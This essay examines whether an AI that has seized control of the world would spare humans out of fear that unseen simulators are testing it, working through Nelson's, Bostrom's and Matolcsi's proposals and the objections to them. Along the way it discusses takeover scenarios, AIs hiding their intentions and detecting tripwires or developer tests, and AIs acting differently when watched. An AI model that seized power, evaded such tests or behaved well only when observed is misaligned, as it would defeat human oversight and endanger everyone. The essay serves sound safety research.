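# Whether AI systems with learned, heuristic values would be deterred by the possibility of unseen watchers

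## How uncertainty about unseen watchers is supposed to restrain an AI

Some AI safety research concerns systems that could one day take control of the world from humans and whose goals might give them no reason to keep humans alive. Once such a system had taken control, people could neither stop nor threaten it. A few writers have therefore considered whether the system's uncertainty could restrain it. It could not rule out that its world is a simulation or a staged test, run by someone who will reward it for leaving humans alone or punish it for killing them. The deterrence argument is that this uncertainty gives an AI a reason to spare humans.

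Defenders of this argument usually assume an agent that multiplies probabilities by stakes and chooses the action with the highest total. Today's AI systems learn their habits in training, and they might respond to a remote possibility as most people do, by carrying on as before. The argument could therefore be sound for an ideal reasoner and still not change how a real AI system behaves.

### The calculation

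An agent's credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the action, then adds the results. A one-in-ten chance of an outcome with utility 50, and a nine-in-ten chance of nothing, has an expected utility of 5, so it beats a certain 4. An expected-utility maximizer always picks the action with the highest expected utility, counting every possible outcome, however unlikely.

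Suppose that a maximizer can either kill everyone and use the whole Earth, or spare humans and make do with the rest of the universe. Write *p* for its credence that a watcher exists who will reward it for sparing them, *G* for what it gains by sparing them if that watcher exists, and *c* for what sparing them costs if no such watcher exists. Sparing humans is the better choice when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

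or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *G*). If *G* is 99 times *c*, any credence above 1 percent is enough. Punishment fits the same formula, with *G* standing for the loss that the AI avoids. The argument draws its force from the size of *c*: to an AI that expects to spread through space, one planet is a tiny part of the total, and a small credence may then tip the balance.

### Ordinary and speculative observers

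The credence *p* can rest on very different grounds. An ordinary observer is a watcher that the AI has met or has direct signs of. The standard example is a developer running a test, which the AI may detect by noticing that its supposed employer has no customers or that its instructions resemble those of a known test. A speculative observer is a watcher that the AI has only general arguments for believing in, such as the operator of a simulation that contains everything the AI has ever seen.

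A system can respond to an ordinary observer without reasoning about observers. Several carmakers sold cars whose engine software recognised emissions test conditions and cut emissions only then. Engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but a program that learned by trial and error to satisfy both the tester and the driver could have developed it too, by using whatever cue distinguishes the laboratory from the road. A good enough simulation offers no cue that it is a simulation, so a system inside it can take the simulation's operators into account only by reasoning that they might exist.

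The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known argument in 2003. A civilisation with far more computing power than ours could run huge numbers of detailed simulations of its own past. Unless nearly all civilisations die out before they reach that point, or nearly all of the survivors decline to run such simulations, most minds with experiences like ours are simulated, and we should think it likely that we are too. Philosophers dispute the last step, partly because the simulated people might differ from us in ways that we could check. An AI could apply the same reasoning to itself, and the probability it reached would be equally open to dispute.

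### Nelson's promise and Bostrom's anthropic capture

Rolf Nelson turned this into a plan in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superhuman AI. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) describes a recent version in which the simulators reward the AI with planets, and cites Nelson's message as the earliest mention Matolcsi knows of.

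Nelson imagined a rogue AI in 2040 whose only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. He proposed making a public promise decades in advance. If humanity ends up with a friendly AI instead, the people who made the promise will ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI, with the beliefs, goals and observations the original would have had, and run the copy until it decides whether to destroy mankind. They will let the copy finish its calculation if it spares mankind, and shut it down before it finishes if it attacks. A real rogue AI that has read the promise on the internet cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy.

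The choice of goal matters in this story because a finished calculation is worth as much to the AI inside a simulation as in base reality, the world that is not itself a simulation. An AI that wants paperclips and counts only those in base reality would gain nothing from being allowed to continue inside a simulation, so its *G* is zero unless the simulators reward it in base reality.

Nelson worked out the numbers that autumn in a series of blog posts ending with *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). He used a variant of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which treats every program that could be producing its observations as a hypothesis and favours the shorter ones. Full control of the world is worth 1 to this agent, and control that leaves people reasonable freedom is worth 0.999. If the agent is in a simulation and takes everything, the simulators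 cut off its reward and it gets 0. Restraint therefore loses the agent 0.001 if it is not in a simulation and gains it 0.999 if it is. The condition above then gives a threshold of exactly 0.001, so restraint is the better choice if the agent's credence that it is in a simulation is higher than that.

Nelson added a coin toss to supply that credence. Alice can build a friendly AI and Bob will build AIXI by mistake, but nobody knows which of them is which. A coin decides who goes ahead. Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build AIXI inside a simulation and show it what it would have seen had Bob won. AIXI then has two hypotheses that describe the same history up to the toss and differ mainly in how they locate AIXI in the world. Each extra binary digit in a hypothesis halves its probability, so ten extra digits reduce it to about a thousandth. AIXI therefore restrains itself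 as long as the simulation hypothesis takes no more than about ten extra digits to state.

Even here, the result depends on how the agent scores scenarios it cannot compute. Nelson's agent assigns them zero reward forever, so if the friendly AI builds a successor too complex for the agent to predict, the agent ignores the simulation. Had Nelson set the rewards between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1, zero would have been the best possible score, and the same agent would have sought out scenarios it could not compute. Shifting the scale makes no difference to an ideal expected-utility maximizer, but it makes a large difference to an agent that has to take computational shortcuts, as every real agent does.

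Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but was worth trying given the stakes. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he listed further doubts, two of which apply directly to the formula. Changing its plans at all might carry some minimum cost or risk for the AI, so *c* would never be as small as the argument requires. Other simulation arguments might also outweigh this one. If the AI gives credence *q* to watchers who would reward a takeover by the same amount *G*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *G* > (1 − *p* − *q*) × *c*. If it finds both sorts of watcher equally likely, no reward is large enough to restrain it. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why simulators would favour humans, as well as why they might exist.

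Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises it as the AI thinking that it might be in a simulation and so trying to behave in the way that the simulators will reward. Bostrom put this among the methods for limiting what an AI can do, alongside tripwires, which are tests that developers run without the system's knowledge and that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. A tripwire involves an ordinary observer and works even on an AI that has never thought about being watched, whereas anthropic capture works only through the AI's own reasoning. If humanity is in base reality and the AI does not follow the argument through, nothing happens to it. Later writing has kept Nelson's name on the proposal. *Message to Any Future AI*, a text meant to persuade future AI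 systems, calls it "Rolf Nelson's attack".

### Four steps from a possibility to a change of behaviour

Nelson freely admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever accept such reasoning in their own lives. What he wanted to know was whether an AI might accept it all the same. Before a speculative observer changes what a system does, four things have to happen:

1. The possibility of the observer occurs to the system.
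2. The system gives that possibility a credence above zero.
3. It weighs the credence against the stakes.
4. The result prevails over the system's other drives.

An ideal expected-utility maximizer completes all four steps by definition. It considers every outcome, dismisses no possibility, and has no habits that could override the calculation. The calculation may still favor acting against humans if *p* is too low. Most systems that people can build will rely at least partly on heuristics, which are learned rules of action that work in familiar situations without calculating over all outcomes. Such a system could stop at any of the four steps.

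Nelson recognized several of these obstacles in December 2007, when he listed ways an AI could turn out "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considered simulations. Its way of reasoning might reject the simulation hypothesis outright, or its makers, confident that their own world is real, might program in an axiom that the AI's world is real too. One item on the list fits trained systems especially well. If the AI came about through an evolutionary process, the rule "I will act as though I am not in a Simulation" might be useful enough to become fixed. An AI with that rule could discuss simulations fluently, and even assign a fair probability to being in one, without that ever affecting its decisions. Another AI might complete the calculation but refuse to act on it because it has a standing rule against letting anyone manipulate it through rewards or punishments.

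People also tend to ignore arguments of this kind. In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga published a human version, in which the villain Dr. Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, with some discomfort, that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell which of the two he is. In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson guesses that Elga himself would not surrender, but concedes that nobody can test this. By 2012 Nelson took human indifference more seriously, and allowed that whatever makes people ignore simulation arguments might also apply to many other powerful minds, perhaps all of them. The comparison between people and AIs is imperfect, because developers do run AI systems in artificial environments, which gives an AI a reason to doubt its surroundings that no human has. But this is a reason to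 suspect ordinary observers, such as developers running a test. An AI would need a further inference to suspect that someone is simulating its universe.

Nelson called it irrational for an AI to reject or fail to consider the hypothesis that it might be simulated, in the sense that all the AIs in that position, real and simulated, would on average achieve more of their goals if they accepted it. That may be right, but it gives no reason to expect training to correct the fault, because nothing in training measures that average.

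### What training by reward does

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To make a language model, developers first train the network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the weights after each error to make the right continuation slightly more probable. They usually then train it by reward. The network attempts a task, and a grader, which can be a person, a program that checks the answer, or another model, scores the attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the network develops whatever internal mechanisms tend to earn good scores.

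The training algorithm uses the designers' scoring rule to adjust the network's weights, and the finished network can run without any score. This differs from a utility function, which an expected-utility maximizer uses whenever it chooses, though the two can look alike. The designers could not install a utility function instead, because nobody knows how to write a formula that ranks every possible state of the world as people would want, and a network's weights contain no labelled place to put one.

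Many different networks could get the same scores in training. One might have learned to work out what the grader wants and provide it, another might care about the people it serves, and a third might follow thousands of narrow rules that happened to suit the training tasks. These networks behave alike in the situations developers tested but may behave differently in unfamiliar ones, and a chance to seize the world would be extremely unfamiliar. Matolcsi is hopeful about how an AI would handle this. He thinks that guessing what the operators of a simulation would reward is similar to predicting which answer will win approval in training, only harder. That seems reasonable for a network that learned to please the grader, provided that its interest in approval extends to graders it has never met. It is much less clear why a network made of narrow rules would consider what the operators want.

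Training makes one of the four steps easy. A language model that has read much of the internet has very likely read about simulation arguments, possibly including Nelson's and Matolcsi's own posts, so the possibility of unseen watchers can occur to it. Training does less to make it act on that possibility, since graders constantly reward behavior during training and no operator of a simulated universe has ever visibly rewarded anything. Coherence arguments, which hold that an agent that is not an expected-utility maximizer can be led into sure losses, suggest that a capable enough system would come to do the full calculation anyway. Shard theory, which holds that learned values are active only in situations like those that formed them, suggests that the system might never do that calculation.

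## An AI offered ten planets for sparing one

The deterrence argument is easier to test once someone specifies what the watchers would offer. In September 2024, David Matolcsi did this in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong that drew about 170 comments. Most of the debate concerned an ideal expected-utility maximizer, but Matolcsi doubted that the first AI to take over the world would be one, and he designed part of his offer for an AI that reasons less well.

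### The terms

If humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its values and then settles a large part of the universe, Matolcsi wants people to spend a small fraction of their wealth simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, an AI with other goals will seize control, and the simulators will watch what it does next. If it leaves the humans alone, the simulators will reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, on condition that it doesn't torture sentient beings there. If it harms the humans, the simulators will stop it and at most give it a computer to keep running on. An AI that takes over in base reality can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations, so the offer applies to it too.

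Take a paperclip maximizer, the field's stock example of an AI whose goal gives it no reason to keep people alive. Let *p* be its credence that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations, and suppose for now that the only alternative is base reality. If it is in a simulation, sparing humans gains it ten planets. If it is in base reality, sparing them costs it one planet, the Earth. Sparing them produces more paperclips on average when

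*p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 1

which means when *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent. Matolcsi would pay only two planets to an AI that killed many people but permanently left some population alive and free, and up to twenty to one that also improved life on Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't mind. If sparing humans still costs the AI one planet, the threshold is 1/3 for the lower reward and 1/21 for the higher one.

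An AI could reach a credence of this size by counting takeovers. Suppose that a fraction *w* of civilizations like ours keep control of their AI, and that each of these runs *n* simulations in which an AI takes over. The other 1 − *w* lose control, so there are *wn* simulated takeovers for every 1 − *w* in base reality. An AI that can't tell whether it is simulated should then have a credence of *wn* / (*wn* + 1 − *w*) that it is. In Matolcsi's example, half of all civilizations keep control and each runs two simulations, which gives 2/3. If only 1 percent keep control, ten simulations each give a credence just above 1/11.

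Sparing Earth probably means giving up more than one planet. An AI that keeps Earth habitable can't turn the whole surface into factories, which may delay its spread through space. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Because alien civilizations might claim territory in the meantime, Matolcsi raises the loss to at most one part in a hundred million, and suggests setting aside one part in ten million to compensate the AI. The AI still gets back ten times what it gives up, so the threshold stays at 1/11.

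A commenter thought the AI would have more pressing worries, because each year it delays expanding is another year in which someone could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could strike. The offer is also weakest during the takeover. Matolcsi would deduct planets in proportion to the number of people killed, but he admits this would hardly matter to an AI racing to be the first to control the universe.

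### A version that needs only a tiny probability

At around the same time, another LessWrong post, *Alignment by default*, made an argument similar to Matolcsi's but with very different numbers. It was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had considered an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson shell. To leave a gap large enough to light the Earth, the AI would have to give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the share that falls on Earth. He argued that even this was too much to hope for. *Alignment by default* answered that the AI would surely assign a higher probability than this fraction to being in a simulation that tests whether it spares its creators.

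The formula for the threshold, *c* / (*c* + *G*), gives a very low credence for this version. If the AI loses everything by failing the test, *G* is its whole income and *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that income, so the threshold is also about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 2.2 billion.

Suppose that an AI treats anything less likely than one in a million as impossible. (Other agents may be able to exploit this rule.) If the AI has a credence of 20 percent in Matolcsi's simulators, it makes the same calculation as an ideal maximizer. It expects to gain two planets by sparing humans and to lose 0.8, so it accepts. If it has a credence of one in ten million in the test that *Alignment by default* describes, it rounds this to zero and takes the sunlight. An ideal maximizer with the same credence would spare the Earth, because one in ten million is more than 200 times the minimum credence that would justify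 doing so.

That example is fair. In the comments on *Alignment by default*, its author guesses that the true probability exceeds 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ "by a few orders of magnitude". Raising it by three orders of magnitude gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is still less than one in a million. People often object to arguments about simulations by saying that a sensible agent ignores remote possibilities with huge stakes. This is a good objection to *Alignment by default*, but Matolcsi's simulators can avoid it by running enough simulations to make the possibility likely.

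Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task, since one more planet is worth little to it. The simulators would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shares human values, give it a 50 percent chance if it only spared the humans, and give it at most a 25 percent chance if it harmed them. He later accepted that other simulators could make the same AI similar offers, which makes it less likely to hand over power.

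### Why the decision falls to a young AI

An AI that knows it is in base reality has no reason to accept an offer like this, and a mature superintelligence might be able to find out. It could design successors clever enough to see through any deception, or start settling other star systems, which would force the simulators to simulate much more. Matolcsi therefore specifies the order in which the AI must act. After taking control, it must first prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs, then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes much smarter or learns enough to work out whether it is simulated, and the simulators will treat any attempt to find out as a breach.

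Once it has bound itself, the AI may go on to conquer the rest of the universe. Its credence that it is in a simulation will fall as it spreads, because it will doubt that anyone would bother to simulate so much, but by then it can no longer kill the humans. *Alignment by default* argues from the tester's point of view that an AI can't be trusted if it stops believing in the test when it sees evidence of being in the real world, because it will find that evidence as soon as anyone releases it. The paper therefore predicts that a rational AI would refuse to lower its credence at all, although it is hard to see why an AI in base reality would gain by this.

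The AI therefore makes the decision as it is around the time of the takeover, with the values and habits of reasoning that training gave it. Anything it might conclude or come to value after a thousand years of reflection would come too late to affect the decision. A young AI is easier to keep in doubt about whether it is simulated and is less likely to resemble an ideal maximizer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agreed with much of the post, pointed out that sparing humans disadvantages the AI most during the takeover and just after it, when it may still be poor at predicting what a distant civilization would do. Binding itself is also difficult, because making a lasting change to its own goals would require the AI to solve much of the alignment problem. Matolcsi thinks it would need to do this anyway before building smarter successors.

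*The Reverse Basilisk*, a 2022 post by Dunning K., describes an imagined AI that has learned that its world is a human test and wonders whether the humans outside are part of a larger test. A commenter objected that anyone able to fool a superintelligence could also learn what it would do by studying its code, and so would not need to run it. Others replied that predicting a program's behavior by inspection might be far harder than building a convincing world for it. Either way, the objection applies mainly to simulators who want to find out whether an AI is safe. Matolcsi's simulators run their simulations to give AIs elsewhere a reason to doubt that they are in base reality, and inspecting code would not achieve that.

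### Objections that apply even to an ideal maximizer

Nelson worried that other simulation arguments might outweigh his own, and a critic gave examples in the comments on *Alignment by default*. The simulators might be testing how well the AI designs a Dyson shell or achieves its own goals, or they might be an AI rehearsing the best way to get rid of humanity. The AI knows nothing about the world outside, so it has no grounds for thinking the simulators want mercy. In response, the author at first claimed only that we should be unsure what would happen, which would still be better than near-certain doom. A revised version of the argument made the stronger claim that hardly anyone would run a simulation to reward the killing itself, and that in most of the other cases the deaths would be a by-product the AI could avoid while giving up almost nothing. That is a reasonable reply unless the simulators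 keep only the best performer, in which case losing even a tiny amount of resources could be fatal.

Matolcsi has a fuller answer, because his argument rests on which simulators are plausible rather than on one remote possibility outweighing all the others. He expects an AI to ask who would want to simulate Earth when it is building advanced AI. The obvious candidates are the descendants of a world like this one, either humans or AIs, and he thinks the humans have at least as strong a motive. They might remember fearing for their families and be willing to give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas few other simulators would care about Earth in particular. The argument can also tolerate some simulators who want the opposite. If the AI gives 30 percent credence to Matolcsi's simulators, it will still spare humans as long as its credence in equally generous simulators who reward killing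 them is below about 26 percent. Matolcsi concedes that the AI might think of so many possible simulators that it gives up on pleasing any of them, but he considers this unlikely.

Another commenter suggested that if an AI should be kind to humans in case humans are running the simulation, perhaps humans should be kind to crows in case the simulators descend from crows. Matolcsi agreed that people should treat animals well but thought this was a poor reason to do so. Crows never feared losing a war to primates and never promised to reward primates who were kind to them, whereas people have already made such promises to AIs.

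Lucius Bushnaq, another AI safety researcher, objected that an AI that wins could run simulations too. Suppose that humanity's chance of winning is *w* and that, if it wins, it will run *s* simulations. If the AI wins, it can run *r* simulations of its own youth in which taking everything is the more profitable choice. Weighted by their chances, the human-run simulations number *ws*. The situations in which taking everything pays number (1 − *w*) × (*r* + 1), where the extra 1 is the takeover in base reality. If the AI wants its younger self to have a credence of only *p′* in the human-run simulations, it needs

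*ws* / (*ws* + (1 − *w*)(*r* + 1)) = *p′*

When *w* and *p′* are small, the solution is roughly *r* = *s* × *w* / *p′*. If humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning and would run a million simulations, about 100,000 counter-simulations lower the young AI's credence to 1 percent, and about 10,000 lower it to 1/11. The AI needs far fewer simulations than humanity because it wins far more often.

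However, a counter-simulation has to offer a reward, because a maximizer that counts only real paperclips ignores simulations that offer it none of them. Matolcsi therefore replied that the AI would give up the most in rewards, and that it would have to offer more than people who might value Earth at many planets. In the example above, if 10,000 counter-simulations each offered one planet, the AI would give up 10,000 planets to gain a single Earth. It could lose less by rewarding copies of itself that would make the same paperclips anyway, but that would create no extra paperclips, so an ideal maximizer would not count it as a reward.

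Bushnaq's more basic objection was that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to a good reasoner. He compared the situation to two people who could fight over a pie. If one is almost certain to win, a negotiated settlement gives the other a slice about as large as their chance of winning. If humanity's chance is tiny, its slice might be enough for one more year of life but not a billion. Greenblatt accepted the principle but thought that keeping people alive would take only about one hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources, so even a small chance of winning might be enough.

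Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose earlier criticism of such schemes Matolcsi was answering, doubted that the survivors would have enough to offer even this. His objection relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events at the atomic scale split reality into branches of different weights. Humans in the branches where things went well would be compensating AIs in the branches where things went badly. A 20 percent estimate of humanity's chances doesn't imply that humanity wins in 20 percent of the branches, because the estimate may only reflect ignorance about an outcome that is already nearly fixed. If winning took 75 lucky coin tosses, the winning branches would have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². The winners could then give away everything they owned and still not make up for the loss of one star to the AIs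 in the losing branches.

Soares used that number to show how low humanity's chances would have to be before the deal failed, not to estimate those chances. A branch that split off decades ago would have had more opportunities for good luck, partly because different people would have been born. But its survivors would be less like us and would have far more doomed populations to rescue.

Matolcsi replied that any reasonably similar civilization would do, including one that split off 200 years ago. Greenblatt argued that odds as bad as 2⁻⁷⁵ were hard to reconcile with Soares's own decision to work on AI safety. Small quantum events decided whether Soares was born, so if his existence reduces the risk by even one in ten billion, that luck alone changes the outcome in a far larger share of branches than 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt admitted that bargaining would still be difficult if only one branch in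 ten billion survived. Soares granted that 75 lucky tosses starting fifty years ago would very likely be enough, and said he had meant the number for people who could already hear the AI's factories coming.

Greenblatt also suggested that civilizations could insure one another. If three planets each had an independent 50 percent chance of losing control to their AI, their inhabitants could agree that any planet that kept control would reward the AIs on the others for sparing their creators. All three populations would survive unless all three planets lost control, which reduces each population's risk from one in two to one in eight. Soares replied that the failures would probably be correlated, and that a competent civilization would be as reluctant to insure ours as people are to insure a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour.

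Matolcsi and Soares continued their discussion in private while working out the terms of a bet, and Soares withdrew one of his arguments. He had claimed that simulators could never pick out the AIs that actually exist from the vast number they could imagine. He now accepted that they could wait until a nearby species was about to lose control of its own AI, and test that one. He still thought the scheme amounted to an AI selling human minds to aliens, some of whom might want them for strange purposes.

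The AI would also have to believe that the survivors will keep their promise. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on decision theory, compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. Even serious doubt would not make the deal worthless. If the AI sees a 50% chance that the simulators will keep the promise, ten promised planets are worth five to it, and the threshold rises from 1/11 to 1/6.

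### One large prize or a million small ones

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with Bushnaq about the number of simulations. He thought humanity might well be able to buy a planet from an AI in another branch, but that simulating that AI millions of times was "mostly a distraction". Matolcsi accepted this for optimal agents, but thought his critics were far too confident that the first AI to take over would be optimal. To allow for a less careful reasoner, he would rather run a million simulations that pay ten planets each than one that pays ten million.

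The total offered is the same either way. Suppose that humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning and that the AI must give up one planet to spare the humans.

| | One simulation paying ten million planets | A million simulations paying ten planets each |
|---|---|---|
| AI's credence that it is in a simulation | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Expected gain from sparing humans | 10,000 planets | 9.99 planets |
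| Expected loss from sparing humans | 0.999 planets | 0.000998 planets |
| Gain divided by loss | about 10,010 | about 10,010 |

Splitting a fixed reward across more simulations makes it more likely that the AI is in one, but reduces the reward in each, and the two effects cancel exactly. In general, sparing humans is the better choice when *w* × *n* × *g* is greater than (1 − *w*) × *c*, where *n* is the number of simulations and *g* is the reward in each. An ideal maximizer responds only to the product of *n* and *g*, so how the simulators divide the reward doesn't affect its choice.

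A cruder reasoner might decide whether it is probably in a simulation and act on the likelier answer. With one simulation, it would conclude that it is in base reality and take the Earth, even though the bet favours mercy by ten thousand to one. With a million simulations, it would conclude that it is almost certainly being watched and spare the humans. The number of simulations can also change the decision of the AI that ignores probabilities below one in a million. If humanity's chance of winning were one in two million, the AI would ignore the possibility of a single simulation. A million simulations would raise its credence that it is in one to about 1/3, well above the 1/11 that the deal needs.

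Matolcsi also thought that the first AI might follow something like causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only the effects of its own action. His critics had in mind an agent that follows updateless decision theory and so chooses the policy that does best across all the situations it might have been in. An updateless AI could spare humans because a civilization in another branch has predicted its choice and will reward that choice there. A causal AI in base reality would see no benefit in that. It would need to believe that it might be in a simulation, so at least one simulation has to exist to influence it. Splitting the prize among a million simulations is useful only for an agent that doesn't multiply probabilities by stakes, whichever decision theory it follows.

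Habryka doubted that causal reasoning was common even among humans, citing how people respond to threats. He also warned that anyone who fooled a young superintelligence could expect retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi replied that he was not trying to fool the AI into acting against its interests, since the deal would leave it better off. He added that dividing the payment was "basically free".

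Greenblatt thought that an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would have to be "kind of insane" to care about the number of simulations. Anyone with enough computing power could also run a huge number of simulations of such an AI and demand everything it owned, and humanity would have to compete with everyone else who tried. Matolcsi admitted that this might well happen in the long run. He hoped that the AI would think of humanity's descendants first and make its concessions to them before it met the other simulators. The terms of the deal support this hope because they require the AI to commit early.

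Soares was harsher, writing that if the plan requires a particular kind of silly AI, the real work is in getting that silliness into the AI and keeping it there. This is a strong objection to relying on the million simulations, but a weaker one to including them in a plan that people would carry out anyway, since they take few extra resources. The simulations help only if the AI accepts the counting argument but then fails to weigh the credence properly against the stakes. An AI that never thinks about simulators, or that gives them a probability of zero, will ignore a million simulations just as it would ignore one.

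### Whether an AI could take over and still ignore simulations

Matolcsi listed this second kind of AI among the ways the plan could fail, because it might refuse to give up a real planet in front of it for a reward from simulators it had never seen. He guessed that an AI with this attitude would be unable to carry out the complicated plot needed to escape its owners and take over the world. But he also gave the counterexample of people who are very shrewd in politics and deception and would never take a simulation argument seriously. He left the question open because nobody knows what kind of mind the AI will have.

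The counterexample is stronger than the guess. To take over, an AI would have to predict how guards, rivals and software will respond, hide its intentions, and recognise traps. An AI that never suspected a hidden test would probably give itself away, so a takeover does require some alertness to unseen watchers. But these watchers are ordinary observers whose traps leave signs. An AI can learn from experience to spot those traps, because it gets caught when it fails, but it learns nothing about simulators this way. Training could therefore produce a system that excels at everything a takeover requires but has no interest in simulators.

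Even an AI that accepted the argument might not act on it. Matolcsi thinks that people today are probably living in a simulation, for the same reasons that he expects to persuade an AI, but he tentatively concludes that this shouldn't really change how anyone acts. He explains the difference by saying that the AI can make a good guess about what its simulators want, whereas humans cannot. Even so, his own case shows that an intelligent person can assign a high probability to unseen watchers and carry on much as before. A commenter on his post predicted that simulation arguments would not bother AIs at all unless developers deliberately built them to be bothered, which the commenter said would give them a flaw that others could exploit.

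Someone asked *Alignment by default*'s author whether the first AI or group of AIs capable of taking over would reason in this way, and in particular whether the first to actually try would. The author answered "probably yes" for something like a large language model. For other systems the author did not know, and found it plausible that anything able to take over would also be capable of such abstract reasoning, but found the opposite plausible too. The author thought developers might have some control over the outcome, since it probably depends on the technology and the training.

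This answer is mostly about what an AI could do, but the question was about what it would do. It also skips the last part of the question, about the first AI that actually tries. Matolcsi promises to reward an AI that never attempts a takeover at least as well as one that takes over and then hands power to an AI aligned with humans. An AI that trusts the simulators may therefore decide not to try. Suppose half of the AIs able to take over the world take simulators seriously, and four in five of these hold back as a result, while all the others go ahead. Then Matolcsi's offer could persuade only one in six of the AIs that attempt a takeover to spare anyone.

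## An AI under pressure to avoid being exploited

An AI that ignores simulators early in its development may not always do so. Its developers will keep correcting its mistakes, rivals will try to profit from the mistakes that remain, and it may one day rewrite its own code. If these pressures turned it into an expected-utility maximizer before it could take over the world, it would weigh the possibility of unseen watchers. Coherence arguments are the main reason to expect this change. They try to show that someone could lead any other kind of agent into sure losses.

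### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that guarantees such a loss. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Adam Bales (2023) gives the example of an agent that prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, and will pay a penny for each swap. Suppose it starts with an apple and £1. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It now has the same apple and 97p. After 33 rounds of these voluntary trades, it has the apple and one penny.

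A capable AI would presumably stop doing this. But straightening out one circle of preferences doesn't make an agent an expected-utility maximizer. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
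- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The fruit trader violates this axiom.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise C to one that gives B with probability *p* and otherwise C. This holds for every *p* between 0 and 1, however small.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.

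Independence is the axiom that stops an agent from rounding small probabilities down to zero. Suppose the AI from the earlier example, which treats anything less likely than one in a million as impossible, must choose between two gambles that are identical except that one carries a one-in-ten-million risk of destroying its computer. Independence requires it to prefer the safer gamble, but this AI is indifferent between them.

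Continuity limits how much a small probability can affect the agent's choices. For any prize, there is a probability so low that the agent would rather keep what it has, and for any disaster, there is a risk so low that the agent will accept it to get something better. An agent that satisfies all four axioms therefore gives every outcome it thinks possible some weight, but never unlimited weight. Whether a remote chance of being watched changes its decision still depends on how much it could gain and how much it would give up by sparing humans.

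Bales points out that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some outcome, another penny to avoid a 1 percent risk, another to avoid a 0.1 percent risk, and so on without end. The agent's loss isn't certain, because each penny buys a little safety, though the behavior looks foolish. An AI like this would be the easiest to deter. If it considered punishment by simulators infinitely bad, it would give up the Earth at any credence above zero, unless it also gave some credence to simulators who punish mercy, in which case it would face infinite losses whatever it did.

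### Why the axioms might not constrain an AI

Even if an AI does maximize expected utility, we can predict very little about its behaviour from that fact alone. Rohin Shah (2018) showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For any agent, we can define a function that assigns 1 whenever the agent does what it would actually do after a given history of the world, and 0 whenever it does anything else. A robot that only twitches maximizes such a function, and so does the fruit trader, whose function could favour a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. The same is true of an AI that never thinks about simulators, since its function could reward it for not thinking about them.

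We can use the axioms to predict an AI's behaviour only if we limit what the AI can care about. Bales accepts this and recognises that it makes the argument less attractive. The argument had seemed to predict the behaviour of future AI from almost no assumptions, and it now needs one about the AI's goals. Shah's point is narrower than his readers sometimes suppose. He argued only that an AI's intelligence does not imply that it will pursue goals, and left open whether people will build AIs that do.

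The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid needless losses. Some of the theorems that people cite are not about losses, some concern only the agent's credences, and one assumes completeness, which Thornley questions.

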